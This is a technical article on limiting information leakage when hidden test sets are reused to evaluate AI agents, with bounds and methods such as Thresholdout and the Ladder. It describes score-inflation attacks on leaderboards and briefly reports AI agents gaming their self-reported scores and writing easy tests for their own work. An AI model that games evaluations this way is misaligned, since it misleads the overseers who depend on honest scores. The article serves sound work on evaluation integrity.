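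Similarity between models helps because chance features of the test set affect similar models in much the same way. If the test set happens to contain many easy photographs, every model scores higher, so choosing the highest scorer doesn't pick out a lucky one. Mania and colleagues calculated how many models, all chosen in advance, researchers could test on 50,000 photographs and still be 95% sure that every score was within one point of its true value. The standard method guaranteed this for about 257,000 models, and allowing for similarity raised the number about fourfold.

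Triage agents may well be similar too, particularly if several teams build on the same language model. But luck still affects the scores of similar agents, and its effect is much larger on a small set. If two equally good agents agree, in this sense, on 85% of probes, luck would typically separate their scores by about 0.2 points on 50,000 probes, 2 points on 400, and 6 points on 40. A team choosing between versions of its agent on 40 probes is therefore choosing largely by luck, even if the versions are as alike as the ImageNet models were.

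The size of the test sets may explain much of the good record. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021), a study of how to estimate overfitting to test data, notes that test sets in machine learning typically have at least ten thousand items. The next table gives the expected measured score from the majority vote for an agent whose true score is 50%. One team in the invented programme could submit five sheets before the last of its six rounds.

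| Probes in the hidden set | 5 sheets | 100 sheets | 1,000 sheets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 62% | 90% | Almost 100% |
| 400 | 54% | 65% | 90% |
| 10,000 | 51% | 53% | 60% |
| 50,000 | 50% | 51% | 54% |

A single team could gain 12 points on a set of 40 probes over the normal course of the programme, whereas a thousand deliberate attempts on a set the size of ImageNet's would gain only about 4. These figures assume the team is trying to inflate its score with yes/no answers, so they are closer to a worst case than a forecast.

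Yes/no probes are also unusually easy to exploit. A team that learns its answer is wrong knows the right one, so flipping every answer on a mostly wrong sheet makes the sheet mostly right. With hundreds of possible labels, as in ImageNet, a wrong answer rules out only one of them. Mania and colleagues cite work suggesting that having many classes helps protect a benchmark from overfitting.

Detailed feedback weakens the comparison with ImageNet the most, because it lets a developer or an automated search treat different types of test case differently. Gallego describes an attack in which a program does better on one recognizable type of case and worse on another, so its true score stays the same. A yes/no comparison then reveals which of the two types is more common in the hidden set. In a simulation with 48 cases of 12 types, six such comparisons inflated the score by about 14 points out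 of 100. This version of the attack is extreme, because the program gives up all the cases of one type to win those of the other. But an agent that reads a scenario can easily tell whether it includes an enemy soldier, and scores by category would directly give its developers the information that the attack gets from comparisons.

### Automated search

Evidence on automated search is more mixed than the ImageNet and Kaggle results. Mania and colleagues examined one automated search over network designs and found that its candidates agreed on about 97.5% of CIFAR-10 images. But these were all image classifiers from one family, whereas a language model that rewrites an agent can add a rule for a single kind of case. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) studied programs that automatically choose a model's settings and found no overtuning in about 60% of searches. In the other 40%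 or so, the search had fitted the validation data to some extent at the expense of performance on new data.

Several studies of AI agents found larger gaps. In *AppSci-Bench* (2026), language models built AI agents, wrote their own tests for them and then revised the agents to raise their scores. Scores on these tests rose by an average of 16.9 points per build, while scores on a separate held-out benchmark rose by 3.2. In 6 of the 24 revisions examined, the score on the model's own tests rose but the held-out score didn't change. Reusing the tests explains only part of the gap, because many of them were too easy. About 65% of builds reached a near-perfect score on the models' own tests, usually by the second or third evaluation.

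*Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026) tested optimizers in two phases, introducing new tasks in the second. The optimizer GEPA made strong gains on the first tasks, but these transferred weakly to the new ones or even hurt performance there. *AIRA_2* (2026) cites an experiment in which machine-learning research agents chose their final entries by test score instead of validation score, which raised the share of competitions where they won medals by 9 to 13 percentage points. It attributes the difference to agents gaming their self-reported scores and to the use of one validation set both to guide the search and to choose the winner. The experiment probably overstates the harm from these problems somewhat, since choosing by test score also favors entries that were lucky on the test.

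Search can also make agents better. In *Competing at Every Price Point with Agentic Evolution* (2026), agents went through a series of automated revisions, and their scores on held-out problems rose at every step shown. One agent improved from 0.69 to 0.86 on 900 held-out data-science problems. The gains probably carried over to held-out problems because each revision dealt with a general class of failures instead of individual problems. The scores that guided the search may still have risen faster than the held-out scores.

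How much this matters for a hidden set depends on where the search gets its scores. A team that scores 10,000 versions of its agent on its own practice scenarios can't fit them to the hidden set, and it still gets only six scores from the official rounds. But if the team has saved the text of the hidden scenarios and can work out the answers from a table of probe results, it could score as many new versions as it liked on the hidden set, and none of those scores would appear in the evaluation team's log.

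## Setting a leakage budget

A leakage budget is a limit, set before the first round, on how much the evaluation team may reveal about a hidden set before replacing it. The log records leakage in bits, but the team judges agents by score, so to choose a limit it has to know how far a given number of bits could push a measured score above the true score.

An appendix to *Gaming Without an Attacker* gives a formula for this. Let N be the number of scenarios, drawn independently from the population. Let B be the difference between the best and worst possible result on one scenario, and k the number of bits a team has received. Except with probability β, the measured score exceeds the true score by at most

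B × √( ((k + 1) × ln 2 + ln(1/β)) / 2N )

Below, "the margin" means this quantity. In the invented programme, B is 1, or 100 percentage points. β is the risk of drawing an unusually misleading hidden set, and 5% is a common choice.

### Why the formula holds

The proof counts all the agents that a team could have ended up entering:

1. Imagine writing down the developers' whole plan before the evaluation team draws the hidden set. It names the agent they enter first, and the agent they would enter next after each possible reply. With pass/fail replies, the plan contains one first agent, two possible second agents and four possible third agents. This makes a branching tree of seven agents after two bits. In general, k bits of replies lead to at most 2ᵏ⁺¹ agents.
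2. Pick any one agent on the tree. It was in the plan before the draw, so ordinary sampling theory applies to it. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result from 1963, the chance that its measured score is more than r above its true score is at most e^(−2Nr²/B²).
3. Add up this chance for every agent on the tree, a step known as a union bound. The chance that even one of them scores more than r too high is at most 2ᵏ⁺¹ × e^(−2Nr²/B²).
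4. Set this equal to β and solve for r, which gives the formula.

The tree includes every agent the team could enter, whatever replies the team gets, so the margin covers them all. Real developers don't write such a plan, but the proof still works as long as the hidden set can influence their choices only through the replies. Gallego also checked the argument with the proof checker Lean, assuming only Hoeffding's inequality.

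Each extra bit doubles the number of agents on the tree, which makes it more likely that one of them suits these particular scenarios by chance. The table uses β = 5%.

| What a team has learned | Bits (k) | Margin with 400 scenarios | Scenarios needed for a 10-point margin | Scenarios needed for a 5-point margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 7 points | 185 | 740 |
| Pass or fail in all six rounds | 6 | 10 points | 393 | 1,570 |
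| Its own total score in all six rounds | 52 | 22 points | 1,990 | 7,950 |
| All thirty total scores | 260 | 48 points | 9,200 | 36,800 |
| Right or wrong on every probe | 400 | 59 points | 14,100 | 56,200 |

Even with no feedback, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of 7 points, whereas the usual normal approximation would give about 4. Hoeffding's margin is wider because it holds for any true score and any sample size.

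Extra confidence adds little to the margin. For 52 bits, reducing β from 5% to 0.1% raises the margin from 22 points to 23. Extending the guarantee to all five teams at once adds about half a point, provided they don't share their scores.

### What each bit costs

The last two columns of the table come from solving the formula for N. Each extra bit requires about 35 more scenarios for a 10-point margin, or 139 for a 5-point margin.

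At 8.6 bits, each total score reported therefore adds about 300 scenarios to the size a reused set needs at the 10-point level. A new set that nobody has had feedback on needs only 185 scenarios, or about 275 if the guarantee has to cover all six rounds together. By this worst-case accounting, a team that reports exact scores needs fewer scenarios if it writes a new set for every round than if it writes one big set and reuses it. Reuse is better when each message carries little information, such as a pass/fail result, which adds only 35 scenarios.

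A bigger set also makes each score more informative. With 1,990 scenarios, a total score has 1,991 possible values and carries 11 bits, so the evaluation team would need about 2,540 scenarios to keep the 10-point margin over six rounds. The team could avoid this increase by rounding scores to the nearest quarter of a point, which keeps them at 401 possible values.

Most evaluation teams will start with the number of scenarios they can produce and work out how much they may reveal. With 400 scenarios, a 10-point margin leaves a budget of 6 bits, which is too small to report even one total score. A 15-point margin leaves 20 bits, and a 20-point margin leaves 40. A 5-point margin is impossible with 400 scenarios, even if the team gives no feedback.

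Suppose the evaluation team chose 15 points, which gives a budget of 20 bits. In the sample log from the first dry run, a team that didn't share its scores had received about 17 bits. The evaluation team can still use the same scenarios for the final round of that phase, because the agents are already frozen and can't be influenced by the final scores. Reporting those scores brings the total above 20 bits, so the evaluation team has to replace the set before the next phase. If it assumes that the teams pool their results, the total was already about 44 bits after the dry run, and it should replace the set before the final.

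### How close a team could get to the margin

The majority vote over 100 random answer sheets gained 15 points from 100 one-bit messages. The formula gives a margin of 30 points for 100 bits, so it overstates the damage from that attack by a factor of two.

Gallego's attack, which trades some types of scenario against others, comes closer to the margin. In a simulation with 400 cases of 100 types, fifty yes/no comparisons inflated the score by about 14 points if the agent could fully win or lose each type. The margin for 50 bits is 22 points. Gallego also proved that the inflation from this attack grows in proportion to √(k/N), as the formula does. A better proof might reduce the margin somewhat, but no proof can make it grow more slowly with k without assuming limits on what the agents or their developers can do.

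Honest tuning over six rounds does far less damage, about 2.2 points, which is a tenth of the 22-point margin.

### Description length, differential privacy and max-information

The formula is a special case of a more general result that Dwork and colleagues proved in 2015. Suppose a mistake of any kind, such as overrating an agent or picking the wrong winner, has probability at most p when nothing has leaked. If the messages could have taken M different values, the probability of the mistake afterwards is at most M × p. This approach is called description length because the bound depends on how many bits it takes to write the messages down. The result holds however the evaluation team chose the scenarios. In the proof above, only Hoeffding's inequality requires them to be independent.

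Differential privacy limits leakage in a different way. A scoring procedure is ε-differentially private if replacing any one scenario changes the probability of each possible output by a factor of at most e^ε. Scorers usually achieve this by adding random noise. Developers then can't learn much about any single scenario, so they can't fit their agents closely to the set. The same group's *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) had already made this connection, and *Algorithmic Stability for Adaptive Data Analysis* (Bassily, Nissim and colleagues, 2015) gave a simpler proof with the best possible rates.

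The noise is a serious problem for small sets. *Guilt Free Data Reuse*, the group's overview (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues), states that if the whole exchange is ε-differentially private, the chance that the measured and true scores differ by more than ε is at most 6e^(−ε²N). With 400 scenarios, an ε of 0.11 keeps the gap within 11 points with 95% confidence. But six scores have to share that ε, so each would need random noise averaging about 14 points, and teams could hardly learn anything from them. With 8,000 scenarios, the same ε would require noise averaging only 0.7 points.

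A release can meet a limit on bits but violate differential privacy, or the reverse. A one-bit message confirming that a particular scenario is in the hidden set barely adds to the bit count, but it violates differential privacy. A noisy score printed to ten decimals takes many bits to write down but may reveal little about any scenario.

Dwork and colleagues introduced max-information to combine the two. The max-information is at most k bits if no message can make any hidden set more than 2ᵏ times as likely as before. If it is 10 bits, a mistake with a one-in-a-million chance on a fresh set has at most about a one-in-a-thousand chance. Max-information adds up over successive messages, with a small allowance for unlikely exceptions, so one log can cover both exact replies and noisy scores. With 400 scenarios and an ε of 0.11, the noisy scores would count as about 8 bits, compared with 52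 for six exact ones.

Logging average information gives weaker protection than logging max-information. Most scores come out near what the team expected and reveal little, which keeps the average low, but a rare message might reveal a great deal. If messages reveal at most one bit of max-information, a mistake with a one-in-a-million probability becomes at most a two-in-a-million mistake. If they reveal one bit on average, the probability of that mistake could be as high as 2.5%.

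### How many scores a sample can support

Theorists usually ask how many scores an evaluator can give on N scenarios while keeping all of them close to the true scores. The answer depends mostly on whether developers adapt their agents to earlier scores. If they name all m agents in advance, the error grows only with √(log m / N), as *Calibrating Noise to Variance in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2017) notes. On 400 scenarios, the margin of error for 10,000 such agents is only about 12 points.

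Nakkiran and Błasiok, in *The Generic Holdout*, compare this with what is possible when developers adapt:

| When developers choose their agents | What they get back | Attempts that N scenarios can support |
|---|---|---|
| All in advance | Exact scores | Exponentially many |
| After seeing earlier results | Exact scores | A number proportional to N |
| After seeing earlier results | Scores with carefully chosen noise | About N² |
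| After seeing earlier results, stopping after a few passes | Only pass or fail | Exponentially many |

In the last row, the developer stops at the first pass, so 1,000 attempts have only 1,001 possible histories. Either the first pass comes on one of the 1,000 attempts, or none of them passes. Distinguishing these histories takes 10 bits, which gives a margin of 12 points with 400 scenarios. Counting one bit for each attempt would have given a margin of 93 points.

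Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, used this kind of counting for AI agents that do machine-learning research. The agents could test 50 models and learned only whether each one beat the previous best, with a limit of seven improvements. The first model always counts as an improvement, so the other six can be placed among the remaining 49 tests in about 14 million ways. That is 24 bits, about half of what one bit per test would give. For five classification tasks, with 5,000 to 50,000 validation examples each, they calculated margins of 0.6 to 2.5 points. The gaps they observed on separate held-out data were 0.0 to 1.9 points, and all fell within the margins.

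Part of that precision came from replacing Hoeffding's inequality with a tighter one for right/wrong results. In the invented programme, the tighter inequality barely changes the margin for 52 bits when the measured score is 70%, but at 95% it reduces the margin from 22 points to about 16.

No efficient scoring method can give far more than N² scores if developers may adapt freely and every score must be accurate. *Preventing False Discovery in Interactive Data Analysis is Hard* (Hardt and Ullman, 2014) first proved such a limit, at about N³. The proof constructs an analyst who works in rounds of roughly N² questions and identifies one item of the hidden sample in each round. The questions come from fingerprinting codes, which publishers can use to trace a pirated copy to its source. After nearly N rounds, the analyst knows almost the whole sample and can easily ask a question whose answer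 on the sample is badly wrong for the population. The proof assumes, as is standard in cryptography, that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse. If each item has around N³ attributes, even a scorer with unlimited computing power fails. *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery* (Steinke and Ullman, 2014) lowered the limit to about N², which nearly matches what adding noise can achieve.

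With 400 scenarios, N² is 160,000, so a programme with thirty scores is far below these limits. They matter more for an automated scoring service that accepts entries all day. The results describe how the number of supported scores grows with N but leave out constant factors, so 400 scenarios may not safely support 160,000 noisy scores. Those factors can be large, as the 14 points of noise on six scores suggest.

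Reusing a test set safely takes more test data when the evaluator reports several criteria. Allouah and Duchi studied an evaluator that reports only the best score so far, under whatever weighting of the criteria a user asks for. With a fixed number of criteria, the test set has to grow only with the logarithm of the number of entries. Once the number of criteria is a large enough multiple of that logarithm, the test set has to grow with the square root of the number of entries, as it does for general adaptive questions. The theorem is a reason to count category scores in full against the leakage budget, although it doesn't give a usable figure for a programme with, say, four categories.

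### When the assumptions fail

The formula treats N as the number of independent scenarios, and most triage evaluations have fewer scenarios than probes. Suppose the 400 probes came from 40 scenarios with ten probes each. The ten probes would share the same casualties and setting, so an agent that misread the situation might get several of them wrong. The safe choice is therefore N = 40, which raises the margin from 7 points to 21 before any feedback, and from 22 points to 70 after six total scores. If each scenario had 40 probes, which is in the range that Cohn and colleagues recommend for measuring a person accurately, the 400 probes would cover only ten scenarios, and the margin would be 43 points before the first score.

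Using N = 40 may be too pessimistic if results within a scenario are only weakly correlated. Survey statisticians divide the number of answers by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of answers per group and ρ is the correlation between them. With ten probes per scenario and a correlation of 0.2, the 400 probes are equivalent to about 143 independent ones, and the margin after six scores is about 37 points. This margin is a rough guide, not a guarantee, because the correction is based on the typical size of errors, while Hoeffding's inequality covers rare large ones. The correlation can also differ between agents.

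Scenarios can be independent even if they come from different pools. An evaluation team can draw 100 scenarios at random from each of four categories, and the formula still holds for an average that weights the four equally. It doesn't hold if experts hand-pick scenarios that pose interesting dilemmas, because the set is then not a sample from any larger pool, and there is no true score that the measured score could exceed.

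In the Moment's alignment score isn't an average over scenarios, so the formula doesn't apply to it directly. Dwork and colleagues cover such scores with a related inequality that depends on how far changing one scenario could move the score, which is B/N for an average. If one scenario could move the alignment score by twice that amount, the margin would double. The margin then applies to the difference from the agent's average score over many hidden sets of the same size, which may differ from its score on the whole population.

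The formula guarantees nothing for free text. The one-page report that takes 24,000 bits to store gives a margin of more than 400 points on a 100-point scale. Precise numbers can cause the same problem. Gallego's optimization runs returned three speeds to full computer precision in each of ten rounds, a total of about 1,900 bits, on only three test configurations. A guarantee to within a tenth of the score range would have required about 67,000 configurations, or 530 if each round had returned one bit.

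The evaluation team therefore needs a second limit for leakage it can't count. It could, for instance, replace the set once the features it has disclosed apply to more than a tenth of the scenarios. Under that rule, the team could keep the set after disclosing the missing pulse readings in the sample log, which concern 3 of 400 scenarios, but would have to replace it immediately after mentioning enemy casualties, which appear in 60. The one-tenth threshold is a judgement call and has no mathematical guarantee.

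The count is also too low if information reaches a team by an unlogged route, such as saved scenario text. Bertran and colleagues acknowledge that their margins would fail in the same way if the language model had seen the test data in training.

### What a budget is good for

Many sound evaluations would fail this test. A thousand exact scores on ImageNet's 50,000 test photographs carry about 15,600 bits, which gives a margin of 33 points. But researchers who collected new photographs found little sign that reusing the test set had distorted the results. A large margin shows that the evaluation team can't rule out serious inflation from its records alone, but it isn't evidence that any occurred.

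Bertran and colleagues offer an explanation for the difference. They had one AI agent develop a model using exact validation scores, then summarized its method in 32 tokens (words or parts of words) and gave the summary to a new agent that had no access to the validation data. The new agent matched the original result to within 5% at 38 of 41 checkpoints. The successful methods were mostly short lists of familiar choices, so the models can't contain much of the information in the scores. A triage agent with a long prompt full of special cases might be harder to summarize so briefly.

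A budget is still useful when an agent's score exceeds the requirement by a wide margin. If an agent scores 85% after six rounds on the same 400 independent scenarios, its true score is at least 63% with 95% confidence. A programme manager who requires 60% can accept the result without knowing how the developers worked. If the requirement is 70%, the 63% bound is too low to show that the agent meets it, and the manager should ask for a test on new scenarios.

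Choosing between two versions of an agent requires a much smaller margin than making a claim about either one's true score. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* describes a method, REUSE, that compares the versions on the same tasks and ignores every task on which they get the same result. It also requires stronger evidence as rounds and accepted changes accumulate. If two versions in the invented programme get different results on 60 of the 400 probes, then by the paper's approximate formula, a true improvement would have to be about 6 points for REUSE to reliably accept it in the first comparison, and about 9 points in the fifth, after two accepted changes.

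In the paper's test of REUSE, a system revised a classifier over 200 rounds, always using the same 2,000 evaluation examples. Over 30 runs, a rule that kept the highest-scoring change accepted about 390 changes, 75 of which gave no real improvement. REUSE accepted about 96, and all of them were real improvements. Both methods produced equally good final classifiers, about 7 points better than the starting one. A simpler correction that split the permitted error equally among all comparisons also avoided false improvements, but its classifiers improved by only 2.4 points.

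That experiment also suggests how much harm to expect without a budget. Under the simple rule, the final classifier's improvement, as measured on the evaluation examples, was overstated by only 0.4 points. The greater harm was that nearly a fifth of the individual decisions were wrong. The experiment covers one dataset and one kind of system, and it used 2,000 examples, five times as many as the invented programme has.

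A budget also helps an evaluation team choose between designs before writing any scenarios. The margins are too wide to serve as forecasts, but they show that a table of individual results uses as much of the budget as 46 total scores, and that halving the margin takes four times as many scenarios. The evaluation team should write down its limit and the rule for replacing the set before the first round, because once scores are in, a team being evaluated has an interest in keeping the old scenarios if it did well and in getting new ones if it did badly.

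## Choosing what to tell the teams

Once the evaluation team has set a leakage budget, it has to decide what feedback to give, aiming to help the developers as much as possible per bit leaked. The table compares several kinds of feedback for one team in the invented programme, with 400 independent scenarios and six rounds.

| What the team receives each round | Bits over six rounds | Margin | What the developers still can't tell |
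|---|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail against a fixed mark | 6 | 10 points | Whether they missed narrowly or badly |
| Total score with random noise averaging 14 points | About 8 | 11 points | Almost anything |
| New records only, in 5-point steps | 18 | 14 points | Whether a small change helped, or whether the agent got worse |
| Total score to the nearest 5 points | 26 | 17 points | Whether a small change helped |
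| Exact total score | 52 | 22 points | Which kinds of scenario cause the failures |
| Exact scores in four categories | 160 | 38 points | Which scenarios cause them, and why |
| Full results on a retired set | 0 about the new set | 7 points | How the agent does on the new set |

The noise row counts max-information, and the last row assumes that the evaluation team draws the new set independently of the old one.

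A pass/fail reply leaks little information about the hidden set, but it also tells developers little. If the pass mark is 70%, a team whose agent scored 45% gets the same message as a team whose agent scored 69%. Yes/no replies become more useful if developers can choose the question. In SparseValidate, a scheme by Dwork and colleagues, they can ask any yes/no question about the hidden set, such as whether an agent's score there is more than 5 points below its practice score. The evaluation team limits both the number of questions and the number of yes answers, and stops replying when either limit is reached. With 50 questions and at most three yeses, there are 20,876 possible sequences of replies, so the replies can reveal about 14 bits of information, compared with 50 if yeses were unlimited. Developers can therefore ask many questions if most of the problems they check for turn out to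 be absent.

Rounding scores helps less than it appears to. In theory, the majority attack still works even if each reported score is off by as much as 1/√N, which is 5 points for 400 probes. A coin-flip answer sheet typically scores 2.5 points above or below 50%. If the evaluation team rounds to the nearest 5 points, about two-thirds of these sheets are reported as 50% and reveal little. The remaining third, which the attacker most wants to find, are reported as 45% or 55%.

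### Thresholdout

Developers can score their agents on practice scenarios as often as they like, but they don't know whether those scores would hold up on scenarios they haven't seen. Dwork and colleagues designed Thresholdout to check this while revealing very little about the hidden set. The evaluation team chooses a threshold T, a noise level σ and a budget of B corrections, and then proceeds as follows:

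1. Add random noise to T to get a working threshold.
2. When a team enters an agent, refuse to answer if the budget has run out. Otherwise, work out the agent's average score on the practice scenarios and on the hidden set.
3. Compare the gap between the two averages with the working threshold plus some fresh noise.
4. If the gap is no larger, reply with the practice score.
5. If the gap is larger, reply with the hidden-set score plus noise, subtract one from the budget, and draw new noise for the working threshold.

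The noise follows a Laplace distribution, which is symmetric with a sharp peak at zero. Its scale is 2σ for the working threshold, 4σ for the comparison and σ for the reply.

Suppose the threshold is 4 points and the noise is negligible. An agent scores 78% on the practice scenarios and 76% on the hidden set, so the reply is the practice score, 78%, and the developers learn only that it is about right. They then revise the agent until it scores 85% in practice, but its hidden score falls to 75%. The reply is now about 75%, and the developers have used up one correction.

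Dwork and colleagues tested the method on synthetic data with nothing to learn. They generated 20,000 records, each with 10,000 random attributes and a label decided by a coin flip, and split them evenly into a training set and a holdout set. A simulated analyst picked the attributes that correlated best with the label in the training set, kept those whose correlation had the same sign in the holdout set and was strong enough in both, and combined them into a classifier. No classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%. But with 500 attributes selected, the ordinary holdout method gave an average accuracy of over 63% across 100 runs.

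When Thresholdout controlled access to the holdout set, the analyst no longer overfitted to it, and the reported accuracy was valid to within about 4 points, which was the threshold used. In a second experiment, 20 of the attributes had a weak but real connection with the label. The analyst still found a good classifier, so Thresholdout hadn't hidden the real pattern.

These experiments used less cautious settings than the proof requires, and a different kind of noise. The formal guarantee is that, until the budget runs out, every reply is within a chosen tolerance τ of the true score, except with probability β. For m questions, the proof sets T to 3τ/4 and σ to τ/(96 ln(4m/β)). The holdout set must have a size of order

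(ln(m/β)/τ²) × min{B, √(B ln(ln(m/β)/τ))}

The required test set size depends on the number of questions only through logarithms, so an evaluator can answer a very large number of them if few need corrections. The size grows faster with the number of corrections, B, roughly as its square root.

In a triage evaluation, the practice scenarios must also resemble the hidden ones. If they are easier, or if the developers have trained their agents on them, nearly every entry will exceed the threshold and use up a correction.

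### The Ladder

The Ladder, by Blum and Hardt, doesn't need a practice set. It was designed for leaderboards, where people mainly want to know the best score so far, and Hardt (2015), in *The reusable holdout*, describes it as more accurate than Thresholdout for that purpose. The evaluation team fixes a step size η and handles each entry as follows:

1. Score the agent on the hidden set.
2. If the score beats the last reported score by more than η, round it to the nearest multiple of η and report it.
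3. Otherwise, report the previous figure again.

The first entry always gets a score. With a step of 5 points, a team in the invented programme might see this:

| Round | Measured score | Must exceed | Reported score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62.25% | – | 60% |
| 2 | 64.5% | 65% | 60% |
| 3 | 70.5% | 65% | 70% |
| 4 | 69% | 75% | 70% |
| 5 | 73% | 75% | 70% |
| 6 | 76.25% | 75% | 75% |

The developers can't tell that their fourth version did slightly worse than the third or that their fifth did better. They might abandon the fifth version even if it was a real improvement, but they also can't build on a change that passed a few more probes by luck.

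If each report gives one of 21 values and the value can never fall, six reports can form 230,230 different sequences, or about 18 bits. This fits within the 20-bit budget for a 15-point margin, so the evaluation team could keep the same 400 scenarios for all six rounds. Reporting exact total scores would use up that budget after two rounds.

Most of the saving over six rounds comes from rounding, since reporting every new record exactly would still take 42 bits, compared with 52 for reporting every score exactly. Withholding the scores that aren't records matters more when there are many entries, because with a 5-point step the reported score can change only about 20 times, however many agents a team enters. A thousand entries would carry about 139 bits under the Ladder and 8,650 with exact scores.

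Blum and Hardt measure error as the largest gap, at any point in the competition, between the reported score and the best true score so far. They prove that with a well-chosen step, the Ladder's error for k entries and N scenarios is at most of order (log(kN)/N)^(1/3). The error from reporting exact scores can grow as √(k/N), which is much faster as the number of entries increases. No method can guarantee an error smaller than about √(log k/N), even if developers choose all their agents in advance.

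The error shrinks with the cube root of the number of scenarios, so halving it takes about eight times as many. The theorem is also too general to help much in a small programme. For six rounds, 400 scenarios and a 5-point step, it gives a margin of more than 40 points, compared with 14 from counting the possible histories directly.

Choosing the step in advance is awkward, so Blum and Hardt also give a version that sets it from the data. The step is the standard deviation of the item-by-item differences between the new agent's results and the previous best agent's, divided by √N. If two versions of a triage agent get different results on 60 of the 400 probes, the step is about 2 points. The test is lenient, roughly equivalent to accepting a 15% risk of a false alarm, and Blum and Hardt call it a heuristic.

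They tried this version in their simulation of the majority attack, and adapted the attack to the Ladder by combining only the answer sheets that had set records. The attack inflated the final score by no more than luck would inflate the best of that many random sheets. When they reran the entries from Kaggle's photo-quality competition, the Ladder produced almost the same ranking as Kaggle had. A few entries in the top ten changed places, but most of the top ten were statistically indistinguishable from the leader.

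Evaluators can run a separate Ladder for each team, as in the example. Running one for each place in the ranking is safer if some of the teams are secretly the same people.

### Agents scored on several attributes

The Ladder works because few entries set a record. If an evaluation scores agents on several attributes and people disagree about how to weight them, many more entries can be the best under some weighting.

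Suppose three agents are scored on two attributes. The first scores 90 and 10, the second 60 and 60, and the third 10 and 90. With equal weights, the second agent beats the first by 60 to 50. If only the second attribute counts, the third agent beats both. Each agent therefore sets a record under some weighting, so a leaderboard that supports every weighting has to reveal something about all three agents.

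Allouah and Duchi define the frontier capacity as the length of the longest sequence of score profiles in which each profile beats all the earlier ones by a fixed margin under some permitted weighting. If every weighting is permitted, this length can grow exponentially with the number of attributes.

Because of this growth, the test set for k entries at a fixed accuracy has to grow with √k instead of log k once there are enough attributes. Between those extremes, the required size grows exponentially with the number of attributes. In the proof, an attacker plans a sequence of profiles and weightings in advance so that each new entry is guaranteed to win under its own weighting. The attacker also builds a question about the hidden set into each entry. The question shifts the score too little to change the winner, so the reported best score contains the answer.

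Hiding the scores and naming only the winner doesn't prevent leakage. The attacker can enter two agents at a time, one carrying the unknown answer and the other a known value, and see which wins. A few such comparisons reveal the answer fairly precisely.

Allouah and Duchi also attacked four language-model benchmarks. For each, they took two models with complementary strengths and built thousands of "routers", which send each prompt to one model or the other by a random rule. They could score every router from published results without running a model. A final router then took a majority vote among the rules that had scored well.

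The experiments compared two kinds of feedback. With single-score feedback, the attacker saw a router's overall score only if it beat every earlier one. With multiple-score feedback, the attacker saw a router's score on every task, unless an earlier entry had done at least as well on all of them and better on at least one. The attacker made 2,048 submissions on LiveBench and 32,768 on each of the other benchmarks. Each experiment had 250 trials, each with a different random split of the examples into a reused set and a held-out set.

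| Benchmark | Tasks | Reused examples | Score gap, several scores | Score gap, single score | False winners, several scores | False winners, single score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | 5 | 1,064 | 6.4 points | 3.9 points | 93% | 56% |
| LiveBench | 6 | 204 | 10.5 points | 7.2 points | 88% | 76% |
| HELM Lite | 10 | 2,721 | 4.6 points | 2.0 points | 99% | 1% |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 6 | 1,278 | 11.9 points | 3.5 points | 100% | 61% |
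| Average | | | 8.4 points | 4.1 points | 95% | 49% |

The score gap is the largest difference within a trial between the best published score and the best score on the held-out examples. The table gives its 90th percentile, so nine trials in ten had a gap no larger than this. A false winner is a final router that came first on the reused examples but not on the held-out ones. No final router came first on the held-out examples in any trial.

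The difference is clearest on HELM Lite. With a single score, hardly any random routers beat the existing record, so the attacker usually had nothing to combine. An average of nearly 13,000 routers got a published result when there were ten task scores.

Requiring a minimum improvement helped only partly. With a margin of half a point on HELM Capabilities, the attack still produced a false winner in 67% of trials when the leaderboard reported several scores, compared with 8% when it reported one. Larger margins led to fewer false winners, but eventually made the leaderboard less accurate because it withheld real improvements.

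These were deliberate attacks with thousands of entries, and Allouah and Duchi leave open how often ordinary development runs into the same problem. A team with six entries can't mount a similar attack. The results are more relevant to an automated service that publishes a table of attribute scores after every run.

For that situation, Allouah and Duchi propose the Frontier Ladder:

1. Keep a list of the score profiles published so far.
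2. When a new agent arrives, find the weighting under which it improves most on that list.
3. Add noise to the comparison and check whether the improvement exceeds a threshold.
4. If it does, add noise to the agent's score on each attribute and publish the profile. Otherwise, publish nothing new.
5. Answer any question about the best score under a given weighting from the published list.

The second step has to consider every permitted weighting, not just the one someone has asked about, because an agent that scores poorly under the current weighting might be the best under a later one. The frontier capacity limits how many profiles the algorithm can publish, and therefore how much noise it needs.

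The published version adds too much noise to be useful for a small programme. With four attributes, 400 scenarios, six entries and a 10-point error target, the formula in the proof gives noise at least 100 times as wide as the whole score scale. The evaluation team could round profiles instead of adding noise, and then count the bits it reveals to the teams.

An evaluation team testing triage agents should limit the comparisons it supports. With four attributes and a 5-point margin, the frontier capacity is 81 if the team reports records on each attribute separately and supports no other weightings. If it allows every weighting, the limit that Allouah and Duchi prove is 194,481. Separate Ladders for the four attributes, each with a 10-point step, would use about 52 bits over six rounds, the same as six exact total scores. A team that badly needs to know which attribute is weak might find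 the separate Ladders a better use of those bits. Otherwise, the evaluation team should publish one weighting in advance, report only the total during the programme, and withhold the attribute scores until it retires the scenarios.

It should also check how many probes measure each attribute. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) examined a family of models scored on the average of two benchmarks. The smaller benchmark had 8.6% of the questions but accounted for about 91% of the random variation in the average. If a triage score gives equal weight to one attribute with 360 probes and another with 40, about 90% of the random variation in the total comes from the 40. A team that tunes its agent to the total will mostly be fitting random variation in the attribute with fewer probes.

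### Does noise work with a few hundred scenarios?

Noise-based methods have the best theoretical guarantees for large test sets, but they are not usable with tens or hundreds of scenarios. For example, with six questions and a 10-point tolerance, the proof for Thresholdout uses noise of about 0.02 points in each reply. Changing one scenario out of 400 moves the score by up to 0.25 points, so this noise would hide almost nothing. The set would need about 6,000 scenarios for the effect of a single one to be as small as the noise, and more than that for the guarantee to hold. Dwork and colleagues warn that the settings in the proof are not meant for direct use.

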